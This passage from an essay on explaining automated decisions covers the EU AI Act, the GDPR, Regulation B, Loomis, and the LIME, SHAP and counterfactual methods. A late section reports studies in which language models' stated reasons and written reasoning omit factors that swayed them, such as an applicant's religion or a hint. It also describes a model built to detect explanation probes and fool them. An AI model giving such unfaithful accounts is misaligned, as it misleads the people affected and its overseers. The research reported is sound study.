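Under this arrangement, CK has to trust the judge to notice what is wrong if the judge sees more than she does, but Vredenburgh wanted explanations so that people could stand up for themselves. The process is also slow. CK first won in court in 2019, and more than five years later she had a ruling on what "meaningful" means but still no explanation.

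### Who explains what under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats explanation as something one party passes to the next. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams and judging creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and describe any features that help to explain its output. A bank that buys a scoring system should learn from these instructions how to read a score of 4 and for which applicants the score is unreliable.

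Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that a human being can oversee it effectively. The deployer's overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, resist following the output automatically, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain how the network computes its output. A loan officer could arguably meet the standard with good evidence about when the score fails, which is roughly what Durán and other reliabilists recommend.

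Article 86 entitles a person subject to a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

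The right in Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR in one important way. It applies even when a decision rests only partly on the system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. It is less clear whether the right applies if the bank adopts Buijsman's proposal, under which the network approves some applicants and an officer who hasn't seen the score judges the rest. If the officer refuses an applicant, a court would have to decide whether he did so "on the basis of" the network's output, when the network had only failed to approve her.

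The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under its own authority. If a phone company only buys a score from an agency that runs the system, the agency may argue that it made no decision, and the phone company may argue that it deployed no system. The Court of Justice closed this gap for the GDPR in the SCHUFA case, but it has not had to consider the question for Article 86.

Lawyers also disagree about how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the standard from CK's case also applies here, because both laws give people information so that they can use their other rights. BEUC also wants the explanation to show whether the deployer broke the Act, for instance by failing to arrange effective human oversight, so that the consumer could complain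 to the authority that supervises AI systems. The general argument is persuasive, but this further requirement is a lot to read into the words "main elements of the decision", and few deployers will volunteer evidence against themselves. Górski, who notes that the legislators added the article late in drafting, wants courts to read "explanation" broadly enough to include the kind of justification he thinks borrowers need.

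Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone refused by a fully automated decision would normally use the GDPR instead. Borrowers can also use the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and for a review of the decision. If the toy bank refuses a consumer loan, this directive may matter more to the applicant than the AI Act.

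### When Article 86 starts to matter

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

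The Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since that day.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably can't be used in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk, doesn't apply yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore concludes that the right will take practical effect only from December 2027. Someone could object that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already public, so the right need not wait for Article 6(2).

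Another part of the Omnibus makes this objection hard to sustain. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally covers operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the high-risk chapter's start date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. If that date is December 2027, every Annex III system in use today predates it, and none can have met that condition yet. An applicant who demanded an Article 86 explanation in December 2026 would therefore probably not get one, although a court could read the text differently, partly because a few sections of the chapter started earlier.

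Under the same provision, if the toy bank starts using its network in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, it may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Retraining the network on new data might or might not count as a significant change. Those who provide or deploy systems for public authorities get no permanent exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would rewrite Article 22. A controller could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would make fully automated refusals easier to defend. The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), the European Parliament was still considering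 the draft in mid-August 2026, and further negotiations between the institutions were likely. Until the institutions agree, the GDPR rights that CK relied on remain in force unchanged, and the AI Act does not affect them.

### American lenders and their reasons

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so there is no need to settle whether the decision was "solely" automated, as there can be under the GDPR.

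The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the main reasons when it uses a scoring system. One accepted method compares the points an applicant received for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that at the toy bank those people earn 32,000 euros, owe 5,000 and have lived at their address for four years, which gives them a score of exactly 8. The applicant compares with them as follows:

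- *Income.* She earns 30,000, so she is 2 points behind.
- *Debt.* She owes 4,000, which costs her 8 points where it costs them 10, so she is 2 points ahead.
- *Address.* Her three years cost her 8 points where their four years cost them 4, so she is 4 points behind.

Her notice should therefore give length of residence as the main reason, followed by income. She could then go directly to the mistake in her file.

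The notice can be very short. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary's example is that "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The lender must disclose a factor that mattered even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but need not show that the factor makes sense. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that owning a dog is associated with lower creditworthiness. A lender that scored people on this would only have to write "dog ownership" on the notice. The customer would learn a cause of the decision but would get no justification for it.

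The method also depends on a model that gives separate points for each factor. In a deep network, the effect of an address history may depend on everything else in the file. In a May 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that lenders may not use a model if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The Court of Justice reached much the same view of complexity almost three years later.

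Such a circular is only a regulator's interpretation of the law, and the regulator can withdraw it. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance in a single notice. A borrower would be unwise to rely on guidance alone, but she doesn't need to, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for models that the lender can't explain. The Bureau's attitude does affect how likely anyone is to check that lenders comply.

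### Sentencing by a secret score

American law requires much less explanation in criminal sentencing, where the stakes are higher. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a police officer. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

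Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not learn how it weighed the facts about him and therefore could not challenge the scores' accuracy.

The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the scores, since they came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. He also knew the scores, and the sentencing judge had relied on other grounds and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court ruled that a judge may not let COMPAS determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include the scores must also warn, among other things, that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too harshly.

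Access to the inputs could reveal a wrong fact in the file but not a bad weighting, which was what Loomis wanted to challenge. A warning doesn't fill the gap either, because a judge who knows that an explanation is missing still doesn't know how much less to trust the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The judges could have asked to see the method in confidence, as the Court of Justice now expects European judges to do.

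In 2017 a federal judge in Texas required more than the Wisconsin court had. He let teachers in Houston pursue a due process claim against their school district, which used a secret model of teaching performance when deciding whom to dismiss. He was concerned that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and he thought they needed to be able to check the calculation as well as the data. The parties settled, so the case produced no final ruling.

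### The rules compared

None of these rules requires a complete account of a model's inner workings, and the Court of Justice expressly rejected a full description of the steps as an adequate explanation. The rules for decision subjects mostly require the causes of a decision to be explained, and don't require the deployer to defend its policy. Together, these rules also do little for the wider public, to whom Lazar thinks the powerful owe an account, because the explanations go to individual applicants, deployers, overseers and judges.

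| Rule | Who informs whom | What about | In what form | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to the person whose data it holds | The logic and likely consequences of automated decisions | Clear, plain information, given without a request | Knowing what to expect |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the decision subject, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | A short, intelligible explanation, possibly a counterfactual | Commenting on the decision and contesting it |
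| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Provider to deployer | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and output | Instructions for use | Interpreting and using the output properly |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same date) | Provider and deployer to the human overseer | What the system can and can't do | System design, with interpretation tools where available | Noticing mistakes and overriding the system |
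| AI Act, Article 86 (formally since August 2026, probably in effect from December 2027) | Deployer to the decision subject, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear and meaningful explanation | Using her other rights, including the right to complain |
| Regulation B | Lender to the refused applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal | A brief notice naming specific factors | Finding errors, improving the next application, exposing discrimination |
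| *State v. Loomis* | Authors of the sentencing report to the judge | The limits of the risk score | Written warnings | Keeping the judge from relying on the score too heavily |

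## Simple models, and explaining complex models from outside

A bank that has to tell people which principles it applied to them can use a model simple enough to read. Or it can keep a complex model and find out what the model responds to by changing the inputs and watching the output, which doesn't require looking inside.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions call for a readable model. She disputes the belief that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. She finds that simple and complex models usually predict about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record.

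A readable model, in her sense, is one whose form the developer has restricted so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the subject. For example, the developer might allow only a few rules. One way to find such a model is to search for the one that minimises

error on the training data + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

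An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce three rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those factors, most defendants' files will contain an error.

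But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a deep network. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is mainly an argument against secrecy and needless length.

Her credit example is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes performed no better. If that holds for lending in general, banks may face very little of the conflict between accuracy and explanation that worries Cordasco and Véliz.

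Being able to read a model can even improve its accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it let them find mistakes in the data.

She also suggests why good simple models might be common. Many models usually fit a limited data set about equally well, and a large collection of models probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

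Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since a company can't know that it needs a black box until it has tried a readable model.

A readable model still has to be justified. Anyone can see that the first CORELS rule counts being male against a defendant, and can ask whether a court should do that.

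### What about language models?

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data. She extends her case to images with networks that compare parts of a picture to parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. She says these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

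She doesn't discuss language models, and her argument is much weaker for them. A language model works on free text, which has no short list of meaningful variables. No existing model that a person can read through summarises medical records or answers questions as well as a language model does. Her mandate forbids a black box only where an equally good readable model exists, so it would permit language models for such tasks.

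Yet people can use language models for decisions that could be made from a table of data. The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested as loan officers judged applicants partly on their debts and income. A bank that did this would use an enormous model where a short formula might work as well, and Rudin's mandate would fully apply.

A bank could also use a language model to read the applicant's payslips and letters and fill in her income, debts and years at her address, and then apply a readable rule to make the decision. She could check those entries against her own papers without knowing how the model had read them. This wouldn't work where the judgement depends on the text, as when an employer assesses a cover letter. In such cases, and wherever a complex network really is more accurate, people need some way to explain the complex model.

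### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the best-known methods for explaining a model from outside. It relies on the idea that a model with a complicated overall rule may behave simply for cases similar to a particular applicant's.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few variables, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. In symbols, if *f* is the original model and *x* the applicant, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

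Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a description of it that people can understand, such as a list of the words in a document. *D* measures a copy's distance from the applicant, σ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

The toy bank's applicant earns 30, owes 4 and has lived at her address for 3 years. If LIME makes only small changes to these numbers, it finds

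g = i − 2d + 4a − 30.

So, near her case, another 1,000 euros of income adds 1 point, another 1,000 euros of debt takes off 2, and another year at the address adds 4. These figures are correct. She is 4 points short, so she can see that another year at the address would be enough.

The formula fails for people further away. For someone who earns 20, owes 4 and has been at the same address for ten years, *g* gives 22 points, which would easily get him approved. The bank's model gives him 2 points and refuses him, because its slope for address is 0 for anyone with five years or more. This doesn't refute Ribeiro and colleagues, who claim only that LIME is accurate nearby, but the explanation doesn't show how far "nearby" extends.

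The choice of copies also affects LIME's explanation. If a woman has been at her address for exactly five years, and LIME gives equal weight to copies with four, five and six years, it will report that a year is worth 2 points. But another year would add nothing to her score, and one year fewer would lower it by 4 points. Because LIME picks its copies at random, two runs can also give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users of LIME should not overlook.

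LIME can still expose a bad model, because a developer can see some faults without exact slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right about 94 percent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

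### SHAP

An applicant may want to know how much each fact contributed to her low score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) address this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* with SHAP, a method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference. One way to picture it is to start with the reference applicant's file, replace the facts one at a time with hers, and record how the score changes at each step. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of variable *k* is

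φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and k) − f(S) ].

*M* is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set *S* of variables that doesn't include *k*. *f(S)* is the score when the variables in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have a reference applicant's values. The full method averages this score over many people's data, but using one reference applicant keeps the arithmetic simpler.

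Here are the results for the toy bank's applicant, who scored 4, against two possible references:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of income | Share of debt | Share of address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40, owes 4, five years at address | 22 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| Earns 32, owes 4, ten years at address | 14 | −2 | 0 | −8 |

In both rows the shares add up to the gap between the two scores. (The address share is the same because years beyond five don't count. A shortcut that Lundberg and Lee give for purely linear models would multiply the slope of 4 by the seven missing years and wrongly report −28.)

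The order makes no difference for her, but it does for an applicant who earns 20, owes 10 and has five years at his address. He scores 0, which is 22 points below the first reference. If SHAP changes his income first, income lowers his score by 20 points and debt lowers it by 2. If it changes his debt first, debt lowers his score by 12 points and income lowers it by 10. The averages are −15 for income and −7 for debt.

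Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the gap has three attractive properties. The shares add up to the gap. Variables missing from the case get no share. If the model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

However, the proof assumes some way of filling in the missing variables, and their values come from the reference. The main reason for the refusal is the applicant's income if she is compared with the first reference, but her address if she is compared with the second. A bank that wanted to distract from its address rule could pick a well-paid reference, and every number it gave her would still be true. For the method described earlier, the official commentary on Regulation B limits this freedom by naming the comparison group, people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any law that relies on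 SHAP should probably do something similar.

The applicant also can't learn from SHAP what to do next. She might conclude from a share of −8 that she needs the full five years at her address, even though one more year would get her the loan.

### Counterfactual search

The third method answers that question directly by telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Wachter and Mittelstadt had previously denied that the GDPR gives people a right to have individual decisions explained, but all three wanted companies to explain decisions anyway, in a way that helps people act and doesn't require disclosing the algorithm. The Court of Justice has since suggested that such an explanation may sometimes be enough.

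To find a counterfactual, the computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered file *x′* that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is small when the model's output is close to the desired one, *y′*. The second is small when the new file is close to the old one. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. The suggested distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

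where MADₖ measures how much variable *k* typically varies in the data. So a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also tends to favour explanations that alter only a few facts.

With 8 as the desired score, any one of three changes would have got the toy bank's applicant the loan: an income of 34, a debt of 2, or four years at her address.

Which change is smallest depends on how much the bank's other customers vary. Suppose the typical variation is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years at the address. The distances are then 4/10 = 0.4, 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/3 = 0.33, so the bank would tell her about her address. If the typical variation in years at the address were 2, that distance would be 0.5, and the bank would tell her about her income instead. She would then have no reason to check the address in her file. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving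 people several counterfactuals, which would solve the problem here.

They use a small network to show how much the choice of distance matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored how much each variable usually varies, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 for the network to predict an average first-year grade, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With a distance that adjusted for this variation, a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 were enough.

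The same network treated Black students worse, and some of the counterfactuals for them changed their race. That is good evidence that race affected the prediction. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, if the toy bank tells its applicant only that she needed less debt, she doesn't learn how it treats people who move.

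The toy model also makes the search look easier than it usually is. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what has been proved about the problem. For most kinds of model, finding the smallest change is computationally hard, meaning no known method is sure to do it in a reasonable time on large problems. Decision trees are an exception, and so are models in which raising an input can only push the decision one way. Most software finds a change that works but can't guarantee that it is the smallest. A bank could therefore truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more, when 2,000 would have been enough.

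### Explanation or rationalisation?

Critics object that these methods make up a plausible story about a model instead of explaining it. Rudin says such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and nobody can tell whether a given person is among them. In 2021 Babic and three co-authors called what these methods provide "ersatz understanding".

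Fleisher sets out the argument in steps:

1. The explaining model doesn't compute the same function as the original.
2. It doesn't match the original's behaviour perfectly.
3. An explanation with both faults probably gives people no significant understanding.
4. So these explanations give people no significant understanding.

He accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No gas is like that, and a more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simpler law still understand why a heated gas expands or builds up pressure. Leaving out the forces between molecules makes the law easy to use and shows students that these forces hardly matter under ordinary conditions. He argues that LIME does the same when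 it gives most variables a weight of zero and leaves the few that matter in the case being explained.

This shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be a real one. But physicists know when the gas law fails, and anyone who can read the toy model knows that LIME's 4 points per year stop at five years. A bank with a deep network may not know where its explanation stops being true. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would help by stating those limits, but only after someone has found them.

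Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP sometimes give different answers about which facts mattered most, and that people can manipulate such methods. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can build a model that detects the altered files LIME and SHAP create, because many of them look unlike any real person's. The model gives innocuous answers for those files and discriminates against real applicants. Fleisher replies that we should judge each explanation by its evidence, as we judge scientific models, and that these failures are no reason to abandon the approach.

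*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for using the methods in scientific research on similar grounds. Oh accepts a finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that many popular methods do no better than picking variables at random, but notes that methods designed for a specific task can be reliable. A medical researcher can also treat an explanation as a hypothesis about a disease and test it against other evidence. This is a good defence of using the methods in a laboratory, but a refused borrower can't run experiments on the bank's model, so somebody would have to do the testing for her.

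Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation doesn't have to describe the model's workings. He thinks people can often judge whether a decision is justified from a brief explanation that lets them predict what the system will do. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to know the council's reason, such as its belief that the ban will protect local parks, and scans of the councillors' brains wouldn't help them. He says that by default we should hold a machine that takes over a human's job to the same standard, especially as human brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks.

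His best example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" does not describe the network's layers, but it is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

Zerilli's standard has the advantage of being testable. An auditor could give people the bank's explanation and some new applications, and count how often they predict the bank's decision. But predicting correctly isn't always enough. Rudin describes how journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Zerilli says that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading in such a case, but still valuable if it predicted the scores. That seems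 right for someone studying discrimination. But a defendant who believed the explanation might never check whether the system had counted her prior arrests correctly.

A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens when one fact changes and the others stay the same. LIME and counterfactual search have an advantage on this test because they change the model's inputs.

Zerilli also accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation. If a system malfunctions, engineers need to know how it works. And if it relies on a correlation that nobody understands, people may know the reason for a decision and still be unable to judge whether it is a good one. The toy bank has this problem until it finds out why people who have moved recently repay less often.

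### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul try to work out which explanation methods would best help companies comply with the AI Act. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation is short, whether it names only facts that mattered, whether it names all of them, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then revised every one using published research.

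They then decided which properties each article of the Act requires, giving a mandatory property a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They averaged the weighted ratings within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averaged the groups. For Article 86, SHAP got 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, for an overall score of 0.80. They excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that describe only a model's general behaviour when the law requires an explanation of one decision.

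| Provision of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanations for decision subjects) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (instructions and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 (the provider's technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules that nearly always hold for similar cases. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules, and PDP draws curves showing how the average output changes with each variable. In the study's ratings, DiCE, which finds several different counterfactuals, ties with RuleSHAP for Article 86. LIME scores lowest, at 0.40, mainly because its explanations vary between runs and are easy to manipulate.

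The ranking summarises expert opinion and isn't based on experiments with people subject to such decisions. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights didn't change the order, but they didn't vary the ratings, which involve at least as much judgement.

SHAP's stability rating of 4 out of 5 is also generous. The rating is based on SHAP's results usually being stable for a fixed model and applicant, but the toy applicant's main reason changes from income to address when the bank picks another reference. No property in the list measures whether someone could use the explanation to contest a decision or do better next time, although Article 86 is supposed to help people use their rights. A list of counterfactuals and the data in her file might help the applicant more than the top-ranked method.

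### Asking the model

People can also ask a language model for its reasons, which seems easier than the other methods, but the answer is one more output, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its decision. For instance, the answer may describe the way children learn to add at school when the model added the numbers differently. People should therefore test a model's written reasons as they would any other outside explanation.

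The results so far are poor. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned the applicant's religion, even when changing it had reversed the decision.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but even this reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

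Both models date from early 2025, and the hints were easy to use. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests with hints that took several steps of work to use. The models nearly always showed that work. So written reasoning may be fairly informative about how a model solves hard problems, where it needs to write out its steps. But a model doesn't need to write out any steps to be swayed by a sentence about an applicant's religion, and someone contesting a loan decision most needs to know about this sort of influence.

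Zerilli's defence doesn't cover this kind of explanation. He discusses only systems trained to predict a known outcome, and assumes they are too simple to have deceptive motives. A language model's reasons are brief and usually like those a loan officer might give. But someone who read the reasons in the religion experiment would have wrongly predicted the same decision for two applicants who differed only in their faith.

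## The case for explaining a model by its internal mechanisms

Changing one sentence of a loan application can reveal that the applicant's religion affected a language model's decision, even though the model's stated reasons left it out. Such tests show what a model responds to, but some researchers think they can't show why it decided as it did, because two networks can make the same decisions in different ways. On this view, only an account of the steps inside the model can explain the decision.

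The toy credit model has a unit, h2, that is active for people with less than five years at their address. Imagine a rival bank whose network keeps h1 but handles address history with two other units:

- u = max(0, a)
- v = max(0, a − 5)
- score = h1 − 20 + 4u − 4v

This network takes 20 points off everyone and gives back 4 for each year at the address, up to five years. The applicant again scores 12 − 20 + 12 − 0 = 4. The two networks give every possible applicant the same score, so LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can't distinguish them. But only the first network has a unit for people who have moved recently.

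The applicant has little reason to care about the difference, since one more year at her address would have got her the loan at either bank. But an engineer who wants to change the network needs to know which units to change. The difference also matters to anyone who has tested only some of the possible inputs, which is everyone in the case of a large network, because two networks with the same outputs on the tested inputs may differ on the rest.

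### Seeing how the whole system works

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe most research on explanation as "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a situation, such as counterfactuals for people who want a different decision next time. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods often do their particular jobs. But safety depends on knowing what a network will do in new circumstances, with inputs nobody has tested. They argue that even all the results together are a poor guide to this, because they don't show how the network's parts produce its behaviour.

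Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. The same weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted the apple mistake. A method that highlighted the label as the important part of the picture wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

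Anyone who thought of putting a label on an apple could have found the weakness without looking inside the model. But there are far too many possible images to test them all, and knowing about the units suggests which experiments to try.

Kästner and Crook also think that human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires detailed knowledge of how the whole system is organised. That is more than the article requires, since good test results might be enough to satisfy it.

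They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, with many coordinated experiments, and they answer several objections. One is that large models are too complex. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. They reply that researchers don't have to examine the parameters one by one, because they look for patterns that involve many parameters at once and often recur. Another objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain. They reply that researchers know every connection in an artificial network and can run any experiment on it. A third objection is that the research is too slow to keep up with new models. They answer that findings may carry over from one model to the next. They also see an advantage in slowness, because requiring some mechanistic understanding before deployment would give democratic politics time to react.

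If Kästner and Crook are right that safety requires an account of the whole system, then nobody can safely use a large model today, because nobody has such an account of one. They avoid this consequence by saying that an explanation doesn't have to go down to the parameters, and that a fairly abstract one may sometimes do. This makes their claim more plausible, but it also means that a good partial account could be enough, so we need to know which parts matter for a given purpose.

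### Taking a network apart

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how explainable AI (XAI) can explain a model by its internal mechanisms. It draws on a tradition in the philosophy of science that explains why something happens by showing how it happens. In this tradition, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce what scientists want to explain.

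Researchers begin with *decomposition*, dividing the system's behaviour into smaller tasks and the system into parts. The next step is *localisation*, assigning each task to the part that performs it. Researchers can then attempt *recomposition*, building a model from the identified parts to see whether it behaves like the original.

For the toy bank, decomposition produces two tasks: working out how much income is left after debts, and penalising recent moves. Localisation assigns them to h1 and h2. Someone could then write a new program from this description and check whether it approves the same people as the original model.

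Rabiza uses a real case from Chris Olah and his colleagues, as do Kästner and Crook. Olah's team studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made pictures that activated particular units as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the units of the early layers into families, such as units that respond to lines or to curves. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. Units that respond to fine stripes feed units that respond to short pieces of line, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into full curve detectors. A set of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation is called a circuit. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few English sentences.

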